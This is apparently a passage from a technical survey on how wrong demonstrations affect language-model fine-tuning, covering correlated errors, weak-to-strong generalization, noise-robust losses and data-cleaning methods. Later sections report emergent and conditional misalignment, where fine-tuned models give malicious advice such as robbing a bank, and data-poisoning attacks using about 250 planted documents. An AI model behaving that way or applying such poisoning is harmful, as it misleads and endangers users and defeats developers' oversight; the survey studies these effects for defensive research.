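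Different language models also make many of the same mistakes, which matters because some demonstrators copy from them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

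Averaging numerical estimates has the same weakness. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) combined 30 answers to each rough-estimate question, which typically reduced the error by only 1% to 2%, depending on the dataset. Unbiased, independent errors would have allowed a reduction of 57% to 85%. The problem may be getting worse, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap more as they become more capable.

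### Random and input-dependent errors in language tasks

Zhu (2025), in *Understanding, Combating, and Leveraging Imperfect Data in Natural Language Processing*, compared random errors with errors that depend on the text. In one experiment, Zhu trained BERT, an older language model, to sort English news articles into four topics. Replacing 70% of the training labels with random wrong ones reduced accuracy by only about 10%. This is consistent with the majority argument, because the right topic still had 30% of the labels and each wrong topic had about 23%.

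The input-dependent errors came from simple rules for labelling short news texts in Hausa and Yorùbá. A rule for the topic "Africa", for example, matched the names of African countries and their capitals. About half of the Hausa labels were wrong, and accuracy fell by up to 35% compared with training on correct labels. Random errors at that rate should have done little harm, because with five topics the right one would still have had about 50% of the labels and each of the others about 13%. The comparison with English isn't entirely fair, because the Hausa training set had only 2,045 texts and the English one had 108,000. But a rule also makes the same mistake every time. If it labels every text that mentions Nairobi as "Africa", even a football report, the model can learn the rule instead of the topic.

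The training losses support the same explanation. Zhu tested how well a label's loss predicted whether the label was wrong. When one wrong label and one right label were picked at random, the wrong one had the higher loss 96% of the time under 70% random noise, but only 65% of the time in the Hausa data. The model learned many of the rules' mistakes about as easily as the correct labels.

When errors were random, Zhu could find a good point to stop training by measuring accuracy on held-out labels that were just as noisy. This became unreliable with rule-based errors because the held-out labels contained the same mistakes, so Zhu needed a small set of correct labels instead.

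Zhu fine-tuned large language models to translate and found that 32 high-quality sentence pairs led to better translations than 1,024 pairs of medium quality. Zhu concluded that the models could already translate and that fine-tuning mainly showed them what task to perform. If so, a few good examples are enough, and a thousand mediocre ones also teach the model to copy their flaws. Noise did less damage in languages that were rare in the pretraining data, perhaps because the models were less able to learn the noise's patterns in those languages.

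### Students that surpass their supervisors

A model can still become more accurate than a supervisor that makes systematic errors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. Weak-to-strong generalization is their term for cases where the larger model, the student, outperforms its supervisor. They measured it as the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

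$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}.$$

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of this gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. The student recovered much less when it learned to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

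The majority argument cannot explain these gains. The supervisor assigns one fixed label to each example, so on any given example it is either always right or always wrong. With unlimited data, a flexible student should copy the supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues suggest that the labels bring out knowledge the student gained in pretraining.

The students copied some of the errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the first pass through the data was complete. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

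Burns and colleagues tested which errors a student copies by training simple classifiers on the internal features that a language model computes for science questions. The student could use all the features and the supervisor only some of them, so the student was able to reproduce all the supervisor's mistakes. When trained on the supervisor's labels, the student was barely more accurate than the supervisor. The researchers then trained it on correct labels with enough random flips to match the supervisor's accuracy, and it did much better than its labels. Finally, they added random flips to the supervisor's labels. The student's accuracy was close to the supervisor's accuracy before the flips, so it had removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

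A more extreme test added the supervisor's opinion to the text of every question, so the student only had to repeat it. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to almost zero.

### When does a student copy errors?

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain the gains by looking at similar examples. They consider a supervisor that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule exactly, including its mistakes. A student that represents the meaning of whole sentences places "incredible how bad this was" near other complaints, most of which have the right label. To copy the mistake, it would have to treat that review differently from its neighbours or get many of them wrong too. Their theorem therefore requires wrongly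 labelled examples to have enough correctly labelled neighbours, and the student to give most neighbours the same label.

Such a student could correct scattered exceptions to a rule, but the argument does not extend to a supervisor who is wrong about an entire subject. If every demonstration about a tax applies an outdated rule, the student has no correct answers nearby to learn from.

Lang and colleagues also point out that the usual noise models don't fit a weak model's labels. Class-conditional noise assumes that a random process corrupts the labels, but the input fully determines the label a weak model gives. Bounded noise doesn't fit either, because the weak model is certain to be wrong on some inputs.

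For squared error and students that learn by linear regression, Li and Cai work out exactly what the student inherits. The supervisor's error $e$ splits into a part $e_{\text{in}}$ that the student can represent and a part $e_{\text{out}}$ that it cannot. In the simplest case, the mean squared errors are

$$\text{supervisor} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2, \qquad \text{student} = A + \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2,$$

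where $A$ is the error the student would have after training on correct answers. The student outperforms the supervisor when $\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2$ is greater than $A$.

Suppose $A$ is 2 and the supervisor's error is 5, made up of one part of size 4 and another of size 1. If the student cannot represent the larger part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it cannot represent the smaller part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than the supervisor's. The supervisor is equally accurate in both cases, so a developer who picks the most accurate supervisor may not get the best student. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) likewise found that the student's gain grows with its disagreement with the supervisor.

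*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) explains how a systematic error can act like a random one. Suppose a supervisor identifies car brands from body shape and a student identifies them from the logo. The supervisor's mistakes depend on body shape, which is almost unrelated to logos. These mistakes look random to the student, so they average out as it trains on more labels. If the student also relied on body shape, it would learn the mistakes.

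The evidence from language models fits this account. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that student models improved less when they were more similar to their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for differences in accuracy.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three other advantages a student can have, all from earlier theories: greater capacity, training that stops early, and stronger regularization, meaning a penalty on complicated solutions. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove for one kind of regression that a well-regularized student can make up for too little regularization in its teacher.

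*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses a student model trained on labels from a supervisor that relies on a misleading clue, such as a grassy background when recognising cows. If atypical pictures are equally common in the data the supervisor learned from and the data it labels, the student always does better than the supervisor given enough labels. Otherwise, the student can fail to improve on the supervisor even with unlimited labels.

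Errors by human demonstrators may be harder to handle than errors by weak models. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be good at predicting what people think and say, which would make human errors easy to copy. For example, a model that has seen a common misconception thousands of times in pretraining needs little further training to repeat it.

### How much wrong data is too much?

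Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on sets of 6,000 examples of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were correct. The sets covered code, finance, health and law. They tested obvious and subtle errors separately in every subject except code. They trained for one pass and decoded greedily, and another language model graded the answers to new questions in the same subject. The table gives the share of graded answers that were poor or harmful in three of the subjects.

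| Correct training data | Code, obvious errors | Finance, obvious | Finance, subtle | Health, obvious | Health, subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 85% | 67% | 77% | 84% |
| 25% | 29% | 58% | 6% | 56% | 22% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No fine-tuning | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a quarter of the data wrong, the model gave almost no bad answers outside code, and 5% of its code answers were bad. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that 10% to 25% wrong data "dramatically" degrades performance.

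The fine-tuned models gave fewer excellent answers than the original model. In finance, the grader rated 89 of the original model's answers as excellent, compared with 16 after training on data that was 90% correct. The wrong data may not have caused this drop, because the researchers never fine-tuned a model on entirely correct data, and the point for 100% correct data in their graphs is the original model. Training on plainer or shorter correct answers could have had the same effect.

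With 75% subtle errors, most answers were still acceptable or better. This also departs from the simplest majority argument, which predicts a switch to wrong answers once more than half of the data is wrong. One reason may be that wrong advice varies from one example to the next, while the model's existing knowledge consistently favours the right advice. The grader may also have missed subtle errors in the model's answers, which would make the subtle-error results look better than they should.

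### Errors that spread to other subjects

The learning-theory guarantees in the earlier sections apply only to prompts like those in the training data, so they don't cover how training on wrong answers about car repair affects a model's answers about politics.

Shared or deliberate errors can affect a model's behaviour well beyond the training task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, car maintenance and maths (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Models trained on correct advice did not become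 misaligned.

Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment on average than obviously wrong advice. This may be partly because models trained on obvious errors gave absurd answers more often, and the researchers scored those as incoherent rather than misaligned. Ouyang, T and Jin's results are mixed. When 90% of their finance data was wrong, the model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 39% of the time after training on subtle errors and 23% after training on obvious ones. When 75% was wrong, the order reversed, at 5% and 9.5%.

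To explain the effect, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features. One feature responds to text in the voice of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They suggest that pretraining teaches a model many characters, or personas. When the training answers are consistently bad, the model can predict them efficiently by adopting a bad character, but it then behaves badly in other contexts too.

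Lang and colleagues' theory covers inputs the supervisor never labelled, provided they are neighbours of labelled ones. A model that links car repair and politics to the same character may treat them as neighbours, though they are unrelated in any ordinary sense. No existing theory seems to predict these links.

The two studies disagree about how much wrong data it takes to cause misalignment. Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment when 25% of health examples were subtly wrong, and when 75% of code examples were insecure. The feature for bad characters became more active at 5%, before any misaligned answers appeared. Ouyang, T and Jin saw no harmful answers to unrelated questions when half of their finance data was wrong, or at any level of wrong code.

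Differences in measurement could explain much of this. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways, and that the rates depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off. The choice of model also matters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with over 200 billion parameters. Stopping training early usually prevented it and reduced performance on the intended task by less than 10%.

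Most of these experiments used wrong answers that a language model wrote on request, but the most relevant evidence for ordinary instruction tuning comes from real human mistakes. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on human data, including insecure code from public projects and wrong maths solutions. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but they were also becoming incoherent, and models trained on good human data behaved in much the same way. Among models that remained coherent, misalignment stayed below 1%, and the feature for bad characters was barely active. Honest mistakes may not suggest a malicious writer the way thousands of deliberately bad answers do. The researchers do not rule out misalignment from more clearly malicious human data.

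### Good data can hide bad behaviour

Mixing in good data may only narrow the range of prompts that bring out the bad behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. All the fish recipes, 20% of the set, contained something poisonous, and the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions such as how to make money quickly, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making money in the maritime industry, and 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

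The same thing happened when GPT-4o was trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chat. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25% when the instructions asked for the answer in a code-like format, and still 22% in that format when only 20% of the examples were insecure code.

Noise that varies between prompts partly explains this. The average noise rate in the recipe data was 20%, but for fish recipes it was 100%, and thousands of harmless recipes for other dishes did not correct them. Theory does not explain why a question about a fishing trip would lead a model to give bad advice unrelated to recipes.

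Training on good data afterwards has similar limits. Wang and colleagues needed only 35 training steps of four secure-code examples each to remove nearly all the misalignment they could measure. But Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code still misbehaved when a prompt resembled code, even after training on a further 10,000 examples of good chat. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to repair a model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

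A developer who tests only general questions could therefore miss the problem. Tests need to include prompts that resemble the suspect part of the training data.

### Which examples do the harm?

Bad examples do not all contribute equally. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied sets of 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers and education. For each example, they estimated how much misaligned behaviour would change if it had more or less weight in training. They then checked the estimates by removing examples and retraining the model.

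After training on all the career advice, a model with seven billion parameters gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the fifth with the most estimated influence lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the least raised it to nearly 55%. All the examples were bad, but removing the least influential ones probably raised the rate because the remaining examples were more harmful on average.

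A random 5% of the data, about 300 examples, caused at least as much misalignment as the full set. A carefully chosen 5% led to a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% led to only 20%.

Paulo and colleagues could not explain what made an example influential. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but choosing examples by these traits worked less well than using the influence estimates. The ranking also varied between models, so a list of the worst examples for one model is only a rough guide for another. All the models they tested became misaligned, including small ones, whereas 2 out of 12 did in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

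### Deliberate corruption

The experiments with 6,000 examples cannot show whether the share or the number of bad examples matters, because the two rise together in a set of fixed size. Studies of data poisoning, in which someone deliberately plants harmful examples, separate them. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) found that about a hundred planted examples could be enough to change a model's behaviour, and that larger models could be more vulnerable.

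*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested poisoning at a larger scale, in the pretraining of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Planting 250 documents had a similar effect at every model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Smaller experiments showed the same pattern in fine-tuning. For this kind of corruption, the number of bad examples matters much more than their share of the training data.

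Ordinary errors differ from planted ones because the data also contains correct answers to similar prompts. If 10% of answers about capital cities are wrong, collecting ten times as much data from the same source still leaves nine correct answers for every wrong one. Planted examples can concern a kind of prompt that ordinary data hardly ever includes. Adding more clean data then supplies almost no correct answers to those prompts, and their noise rate stays close to 100%.

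Classical theory covers deliberate errors, but it usually measures success by average error, which makes the harm look negligible. The bounds for malicious noise depend on the share of corrupted examples, so 250 in a million allow only a tiny increase in average error. That average weights each prompt by how often it normally occurs, so a model can meet the bound and still fail every time on a rare kind of prompt. Whoever planted the examples can send that kind of prompt as often as they like.

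## Can cleaning the data or changing the loss replace a second stage?

Developers can deal with wrong demonstrations without judging the model's own outputs. They can correct the loss for known errors, remove or rewrite suspicious answers, or give surprising tokens less weight. These remedies work best on scattered errors, which SFT already tolerates fairly well. An error that most writers share looks like a correct answer, so developers need information from outside the demonstrations to find it. In this section, the noise rate is the share of labels or answers that are wrong.

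### Correcting the loss for known errors

If a developer knows how often each right label turns into each wrong one, a change to the loss can cancel the errors on average. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, worked this out for neural networks under class-conditional noise. Take the earlier example of writers who omit 40% of needed safety warnings and never add a needless one. Their flip probabilities form a table:

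| Right response | Demonstration has a warning | Demonstration has no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| No warning | 0 | 1 |

Let $\ell_w$ be the model's loss on a response with a warning and $\ell_n$ its loss on one without. Inverting the table gives the corrected losses:

$$\text{warning observed: } \frac{\ell_w - 0.4\,\ell_n}{0.6}, \qquad \text{no warning observed: } \ell_n.$$

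For a prompt that needs a warning, the first loss applies 60% of the time and the second 40%. The average is $\ell_w$, the same as if the writers never forgot.

In the earlier case where 75% of prompts needed a warning but only 45% of demonstrations contained one, greedy decoding left the warning out. The corrected loss is lowest when the model gives the warning a probability of 75%, so greedy decoding includes it. Patrini and colleagues also tried passing the model's predictions through the table before computing the loss. This has the same optimum, doesn't require inverting the table and did better in their experiments.

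Both versions depend on having the right table. The same demonstrations could have come from writers who left out only needless warnings. In that case, 45% would be the correct rate, and the correction would make the model add warnings nobody needs. Patrini and colleagues estimate the table from inputs whose true label is certain. A question about mixing bleach with ammonia certainly needs a warning, so the share of its demonstrations without one estimates the omission rate. But writers probably remember to warn about obvious dangers more often than subtle ones, so the estimate would be too low for prompts about subtler dangers.

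*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single certain input with a group of inputs that very probably share a label. This makes the estimate more stable, and the paper proves a bound on its error for a finite sample. It still assumes that the list of labels is fixed and that errors don't depend on the input. If errors do depend on the input, every entry in the table becomes a function of the input, as *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) explains. The data alone then cannot determine the table. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gets around this by assuming that similar inputs have similar tables.

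No such table exists for free text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would need ten billion entries for a single position. A bigger obstacle is that the entries would change with every prompt. "Lyon" is an error after "The capital of France is" but correct after "The Rhône meets the Saône in". Many prompts also have several right answers, so there is no single true label. Loss correction can still work for one yes-or-no feature of a text, such as whether it contains a warning.

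### Keeping the examples that fit early

In small-loss selection, which needs no table, the developer trains a network briefly, computes the loss on each example, and continues training on the examples with the lowest losses. The usual justification, given in *Co-teaching* (2018), is that networks learn clean, easy patterns first, so examples with wrong labels still have high losses early in training. The method in that paper trains two networks that select examples for each other.

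*Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (Gui, Wang and Tian, 2021) shows that, under class-conditional noise, correctly labeled examples have lower losses than mislabeled ones with the same observed label if two conditions hold. First, members of the class that the label names must get that label more often than any particular wrong one, and more often than members of any other class get it. Second, the network must have learned the label frequencies fairly accurately.

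In the Paris example, filtering by loss removes the errors only if most demonstrators are right. If 90 of 100 demonstrators write "Paris" and 10 write "Lyon", a model that has learned these frequencies has a loss of 0.11 on "Paris" and 2.30 on "Lyon". Keeping the 90 answers with the lowest loss removes every error. If 40 write "Paris" and 60 write "Lyon", the losses are 0.92 for "Paris" and 0.51 for "Lyon". Keeping the 60 answers with the lowest loss then removes every correct answer, and the noise rate rises from 60% to 100%.

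Errors that follow a pattern can pass a loss-based filter even when they are a minority, because the model learns the pattern. In Zhu's experiments, the loss separated wrong labels from right ones well when the errors were random but poorly when simple rules had produced them.

The filter can also remove correct answers that are rare or new to the model. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model learns unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so a filter applied early would discard many true statements the model had not yet learned. To reduce this kind of loss, *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) gives some high-loss examples another chance, but cautiously, because mislabelled examples are hard to tell apart from difficult correct ones.

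Selection methods usually also need the noise rate to decide how much data to discard. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods for noisy labels on seven medical datasets in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*. Performance fell substantially when noise was heavy or came from real annotators, and very unequal class sizes remained a problem.

### Losses that discount surprising tokens

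A developer can apply the same idea inside the loss, without removing any examples. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, fine-tuned language models with the loss $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the demonstrated token. This loss is half the mean absolute error described earlier, and it pushes the model towards the token with strength $p(1-p)$, so very improbable tokens have almost no effect.

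The results depended on how well the model already knew the subject. The table shows one model for each of three subjects. It gives average test accuracy for maths and medicine, and exact matches for the puzzles, which use words drawn in text characters.

| Subject | Typical probability of training tokens before SFT | Model | Log loss | $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.8 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.7% | 36.5% |
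| Medicine | 0.5 | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Puzzles | 0.01 | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2% | 0% |

In maths, log loss restricted to tokens with a probability of at least 0.2 did about as well as $1-p$. With a smaller maths model, training on only the most probable 10% of tokens also beat using log loss on all tokens. In general instruction tuning, the better loss again depended on the model's ability. Log loss worked better for a model with 3 billion parameters, and $1-p$ worked better for one with 14 billion.

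The results show that a capable model can do better by ignoring tokens to which it assigns low probability. They do not show that those tokens were false, because Li, Qiu and colleagues did not plant any errors. The puzzles show the drawback of ignoring such tokens, because a model that has to learn something new must learn from them. The loss also does not protect against errors to which the model already assigns a moderate probability. It pushes hardest on tokens with a probability of 0.5, so it reinforces a false token at that level as strongly as it can reinforce any token.

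Weighting the loss differently for each type of labelling error can help. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) tested this on small models that learn to find names in text from labels written by language models. Scores rose by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the dataset. But no single setting suited all the labellers, so the developer has to know which errors each one tends to make.

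### RobustFT: replacing suspicious answers

Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ROBUSTFT*, use the model itself to find and rewrite wrong demonstrations before SFT. The procedure has three stages:

1. **Detection.** The model answers each prompt directly, then answers it again by alternating between step-by-step reasoning and criticism of that reasoning. A checker compares both answers with the demonstration. If they are consistent, the demonstration counts as clean.
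2. **Relabelling.** For each remaining prompt, the program finds a few similar prompts among the clean demonstrations and shows them to the model as examples. The model writes a new answer, and a reviewing step combines it with the earlier reasoned answer.
3. **Selection.** The program ranks the new answers by the model's average log loss on its own tokens and keeps the more confident half. SFT then uses these together with the clean demonstrations.

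The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B at noise rates of 30%, 50% and 70%.

| Test | No fine-tuning | Ordinary SFT | RobustFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.3 | 59.5 / 47.5 / 37.3 | 68.2 / 68.0 / 67.6 |
| ARC (general knowledge) | 82.7 | 70.7 / 61.7 / 47.5 | 84.9 / 84.7 / 84.1 |
| PubMedQA (biomedicine) | 72.0 | 66.4 / 36.7 / 32.8 | 75.8 / 75.6 / 75.0 |
| Drop (reading and arithmetic) | 87.2 | 85.3 / 78.6 / 66.4 | 90.3 / 88.5 / 87.9 |
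| FPB (finance) | 75.5 | 79.7 / 58.4 / 34.9 | 84.4 / 80.5 / 73.2–76.2 |

The last cell gives a range because the paper reports two different figures. RobustFT prevented nearly all the damage from noise, but it improved on the model without fine-tuning by only 2 to 9 points with 30% noise and by 3 points or less with 70%. Most of its advantage over SFT at high noise rates therefore comes from preserving what the model could already do.

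Results from a simpler baseline, SelfLabel, support this reading. Its scores did not change with the noise rate, which suggests that it did not use the original answers. It scored within a point of the original model on four tests. On the fifth, finance, it scored 82.8 and beat RobustFT at 50% and 70% noise.

Detection and selection contributed most to accuracy. On MMLU with 30% noise, accuracy fell from 68.2 to 65.3 without the checker and to 65.7 without the final selection, but only to 68.0 without the reviewing step. Luo and colleagues also conclude that language models cannot detect noise well unaided, citing worse results than SFT from a baseline in which the model selected the data. Their table is less clear, since that baseline beat SFT in 9 of 15 comparisons.

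### The detector must make different mistakes

A model that checks demonstrations adds a second source of information, its pretraining. This helps less when the model makes the same mistakes as the demonstration writers.

Suppose the writers and the model each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and the developer keeps only the demonstrations that the model agrees with. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so the noise rate among the kept answers falls to 5.9%. If the model is also wrong on half of the questions that the writers get wrong, the rate falls only to 12.5%. If both are wrong on the same questions, the filter removes nothing and the rate stays at 20%, even though the model is as accurate as in the other two cases.

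Even if the writer's and the model's mistakes are independent, this filter discards the 16% of demonstrations where the writer is right and the model is wrong. When the detector is the model that will be trained, as in RobustFT, those are the demonstrations it could learn the most from. If a tax rule has changed since pretraining, RobustFT could mark correct demonstrations of the new rule as suspicious and replace them with answers based on the old rule. Showing the model similar prompts from the clean set would not help much, because that set contains mainly answers that already matched the model's own.

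A different model may have learned the new rule, but it can still share the writers' errors. Language models often choose the same wrong option, as the experiment with Colombian law showed. If some writers copied their answers from a language model, a related model is a poor choice of detector.

### Token Cleaning: scoring single tokens

A mostly correct answer may contain only a few bad tokens, so removing the whole answer wastes data. Pang and colleagues instead compare two models' losses on each token:

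$$\text{score} = \text{loss under the base model} - \text{loss under the reference model}.$$

In the simplest version, the reference model is the base model after SFT on 10,000 selected demonstrations. The program ranks all tokens in the dataset and trains on the top 60%. The other tokens remain as context but do not count towards the loss.

If the reference model raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the token scores 1.1. If it lowers the probability of the wrong token "Lyon" from 0.01 to 0.005, "Lyon" scores −0.7 and probably drops out. But if the 10,000 demonstrations repeat that mistake often enough to raise "Lyon" to 0.3, it scores 3.4 and ranks near the top. The method therefore depends on the reference model having learned mostly correct behavior.

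Pang and colleagues tested it on 50,000 demonstrations that language models had already rated for quality. The table gives the average over seven tests. In the last column, the program cleans the data in batches and trains the reference model further after each batch.

| Base model | All tokens | Random 60% | Top 60% | Top 60%, updated reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.9 | 49.4 | 52.0 | 53.0 |
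| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.7 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.1 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 55.0 |

The random-subset control shows that the gains come from the choice of tokens and not from training on fewer of them. Updating the reference model can also compound its weaknesses. For the smallest model, scores on two tests rose with each round, but the MMLU score fell from 57.3 to 56.2.

A stronger reference model did not reliably help. Using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to clean data for the 3B model lowered the 3B model's score on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, from 52.6 to 39.2. The stronger model scored only 21.6 on that test. On MMLU, it scored far higher than the original reference model, but using it to clean the data brought no improvement.

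These gains are mostly not evidence about false statements, because the tokens that Pang and colleagues remove are largely uninformative. *T-SHIRT* (2025) similarly classifies over 20% of the response tokens in existing instruction datasets as uninformative.

### How much does filtering gain over random selection?

Many filtering studies compare a small selected subset with the full dataset. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), for example, selected subsets with 10% of the data beat the full dataset in nearly every evaluation. A comparison with a random subset of the same size is needed to isolate the value of the selection. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) makes that comparison with 5% to 15% of two instruction datasets, and its filter consistently beat random selection.

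The advantage of selecting data often disappears at larger scale. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected 326,000 demonstrations from a pool of 5.8 million and trained Llama 2 7B on them. A random selection balanced across sources averaged 47.5 over seven tests. Selecting for the highest loss scored 36.6, and selecting for mid-range loss scored 41.3. Only two methods beat the balanced random selection, and the better one, RDS+, scored 50.9. With 939,000 demonstrations and a newer model, RDS+ scored 76.1 and the balanced random selection scored 74.7.

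RDS+ picks demonstrations whose internal representations resemble those of sample questions, which normally come from the same tasks as the tests. It does not look for errors, so a gain from filtering does not by itself show that the filter removed wrong answers. The advantage of RDS+ also depends heavily on the choice of sample questions. In the first experiment, samples from general chatbot conversations lowered its score to 47.8, about the same as random selection, but samples from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chatbot requests, gave 50.4, almost as good as samples from the tests' own tasks. In the second experiment, the Arena Hard samples gave only 67.3, well below random selection.

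### What demonstrations alone cannot reveal

Demonstrations look the same whether the majority is right or shares a misconception. A cleaning method therefore needs an assumption to choose between conflicting answers, such as that the majority is right or that the pretrained model is.

Slips and random guesses fit these assumptions well, because they conflict with many correct answers to similar prompts. Filtering them out is most useful when the dataset is small enough for the model to memorise individual errors. With plenty of data, greedy decoding would keep most of them out of the model's output anyway. Filtering can also remove errors caused by gaps in knowledge if most writers know the subject or the detecting model can answer questions on it correctly.

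Errors from a misread instruction are harder to find when they affect a whole task, because the examples agree with one another. Small-loss selection would probably keep these examples once the model had learned the pattern. A pretrained model that can already recognize paraphrases could still flag a paraphrase task with reversed labels.

Omissions need a different remedy, because an answer without a caveat can be as probable as one with it. Loss correction works if the developer knows the omission rate. An expert can estimate that rate by reviewing about 100 demonstrations chosen at random from those whose prompts need a warning, and the estimate will usually be within ten percentage points of the true rate.

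Shared misconceptions and errors copied from a language model are the hardest to remove. When they are common, easy to learn and plausible to the detecting model, every method described here would keep them. Correcting them requires a source free of the same mistake, such as an expert, a reliable reference work or a test of whether the answer works.

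## When does a second feedback stage help?

A second feedback stage helps when the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones on the prompts the demonstrators got wrong. The fine-tuned model must also give the right answer at least sometimes, because the judge can only choose among the answers it sees. In this section, the noise rate is the share of judgements that are wrong.

### What a judgement adds

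In the earlier case, 60 of 100 demonstrators write "Lyon" and 40 write "Paris", so greedy decoding always gives the wrong city. If a judge then reviews 100 answers sampled from the model and accepts 80% of the "Paris" answers but only 30% of the "Lyon" ones, 32 "Paris" answers and 18 "Lyon" answers remain. A model trained on the accepted answers would output "Paris" under greedy decoding, even though the judge was wrong about 26 of the 100 answers.

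More demonstrations from the same people could not have achieved this, because imitation favours the most common answer. Feedback instead requires the judge to accept the right answer more often than the wrong one, which is often easier. Hanneke and colleagues proved that a check can settle questions that no number of demonstrations can. But if the judge also believes that Lyon is the capital, and accepts 80% of the "Lyon" answers and 30% of the others, "Lyon" rises from 60% of the answers to 80%.

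### Direct preference optimization

Judgements often come as comparisons between two answers, which the makers of InstructGPT used to train a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ to the same prompt, the loss is

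$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y^-)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is a fixed copy of the model after SFT, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The two models start out identical, with a loss of 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable than it was after SFT and the rejected one less probable.

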